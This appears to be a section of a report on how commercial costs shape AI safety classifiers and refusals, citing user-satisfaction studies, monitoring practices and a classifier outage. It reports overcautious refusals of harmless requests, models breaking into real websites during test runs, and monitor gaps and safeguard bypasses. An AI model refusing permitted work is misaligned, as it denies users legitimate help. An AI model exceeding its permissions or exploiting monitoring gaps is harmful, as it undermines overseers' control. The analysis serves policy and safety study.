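Users strongly dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals due to the model's technical limits won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

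Some of this dislike was a reaction to unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. These included requests for light-hearted jokes and help with cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% of the time on unflagged ones. Even justified refusals were unpopular, though some voters on flagged prompts presumably wanted the harmful answer.

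*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up. A developer who relied only on satisfaction scores would have a reason to replace refusals with invented answers. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. Seeing refusals didn't significantly change how people rated the other answers, so the drop in satisfaction may be mostly limited to the refused request.

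*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Falling back to a weaker model might have a similar effect.

Ratings don't measure whether people stop using a product. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer by measuring whether refusals made users less likely to send another message. Language models answer with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users continued in each case. Among the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue in seven and had no clear effect in the other six.

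A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect, because people who send risky prompts are more likely to leave anyway. For Koala-13B, a small open model, adjustment reduced the gap from 21 points to 3. Continuing isn't always a good sign either, since in one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

These figures come from free research services, where many users were enthusiasts or testers, and from models released in 2025 or earlier. They measure whether users left a conversation, not whether customers cancelled a subscription.

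The commercial cost depends on how common refusals are and how much users dislike them. At the largest effect Kireyev found, a classifier that refused 0.05% of queries would end eight or nine conversations early for every 100,000 queries. Fable 5's classifiers affected up to 5% of sessions at launch. If fallbacks put users off as much as refusals do, up to about 850 of every 100,000 sessions would have ended early. Most of those sessions would have belonged to biologists, chemists and security staff, who might well have taken all their work elsewhere.

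### Where costs have limited reliability

The clearest evidence is how developers set their thresholds. Sharma and colleagues prioritized limiting false positives over robustness, and Anthropic later loosened Fable's cybersecurity safeguards partly because customers complained. These choices may have been sensible, but in each case the developer gave up some protection to avoid blocking harmless work.

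Costs can limit reliability even without competition for customers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes how Anthropic checks for dangerous behaviour by AI agents its staff use. One monitor checks only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions it could cover. A further filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week by hand. Without the filter, they would presumably have to choose among thousands, so the company misses real problems partly because researchers have limited time to review false positives.

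According to TBPN Digest, Anthropic also eased core safety commitments in February 2026, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. Four months later it launched Fable 5 with the broadest classifiers it had used, so easing those commitments doesn't show that it cut back its classifiers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the case for very high reliability. Their developers can publish a guard model alongside them, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but anyone who runs the model can leave the guard out. Companies that keep their models private also have less reason to block a request when an open model could help the user instead, though this doesn't apply to requests that only the newest private models could help with.

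### Eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure that looks at first like cost-cutting on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 contractors used those platforms, in roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired by one of those vendors.

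In its Risk Report, Anthropic gives a configuration mistake as the cause. The traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. Zvi also blames the flag, and neither account mentions cost.

Saving money would also have been an odd motive. Running the 2025 classifiers on all of the contractors' exchanges would have cost roughly $2 million at Anthropic's list prices, if those exchanges were as long as the Claude.ai exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled. Anthropic was already paying to run classifiers on its public traffic.

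Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises that deliberately tested the model. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, though Claude Sonnet 5 could have missed something.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively changed its assessment of the risk. Zvi thinks the main concern is that similar gaps may exist. As a related precaution, Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

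Such gaps can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. If 2% of harmful requests arrive by a route that the classifier doesn't cover, cutting the classifier's miss rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the overall miss rate only from about 3% to 2.1%. An attacker who knows about the gap can also use it every time. The incident is good evidence that a developer can fall short of high reliability through carelessness, but it isn't evidence that this developer did so to save money. Costs might have contributed indirectly if the company spent too little on checking that its safeguards were running, but these accounts don't establish that.

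### Why a developer might pay anyway

The break-even example assumes that the company can sell its service without the classifier. That may be false for the most capable models, as it probably was for Fable 5. If the company in the example needs the classifier to release its model publicly, the classifier is worth the whole $600 million in yearly profit, which would justify even the old overhead of 24%.

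This gives developers a strong reason to make a classifier good enough to meet whatever standard they or a government require for release, but no reason to exceed it. That standard could fall if rivals released equally capable models without safeguards.

Fallback and verified access reduce the number of customers who leave. In the example, a company that loses 5% of its customers to false positives is $26 million worse off. If nine-tenths of those customers stayed because of a fallback model, the company would be $1 million better off, even with the same classifier. Verified access can keep specialists who would otherwise encounter the most false positives, if they pass the vetting.

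Government reactions can cost a developer money even when nobody sues. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days after researchers bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. The company in the example would lose about $31 million in profit over 19 days. A classifier that cut the yearly chance of such a suspension by 20 percentage points would save it about $6 million a year on average, compared with the $8 million in expected liability.

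Politicians can also demand explanations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in 2026 and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real websites. A member of the US Congress sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered, including whether those were the only incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Users hadn't jailbroken the models in these incidents, but a company that has to answer such letters has a reason to prevent other failures too.

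There is weak evidence that strict safeguards deter attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. All but one of the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos models. However, the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of that period, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

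A safeguard's costs only partly determine whether a company adopts it. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research argues that lost usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but might account for less than half of it. The essay also argues that capabilities research can make a reasonable developer willing to give up more usefulness for safety, if further gains in usefulness become less valuable. A company with a clear lead could then be more cautious than one struggling to keep up.

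### Differences between companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use classifiers or probes on some of their products, so the leading developers have not skipped them altogether. Judging whose safeguards are the most reliable is much harder, because the companies cover different subjects and publish different measurements. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that refusal rates alone rank leading models wrongly on biological research prompts. A low rate could reflect either a precise classifier or hardly any safeguard.

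Strictness has reduced developers' market share less than the simplest version of the argument implies. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how refusals affect users' choice of model. Private models refused more than open-source ones but had larger market shares, because their answers were better. The private models' strictness mainly helped weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts.

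That advantage depends on the gap in quality, so a company whose model is no better than its rivals' would probably lose more by being strict. Open models can be strict too. Meta's open-weight Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in Kireyev's data.

Requiring every company to refuse the same requests would stop customers from leaving a strict provider for a lenient one. But Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that it could also concentrate the market further in favour of private models, because open-source developers would lose the risky prompts they now compete on. A rule that set a maximum miss rate for a few severe dangers and let companies differ on everything else might avoid much of that effect, though it couldn't bind people who run downloaded models at home.
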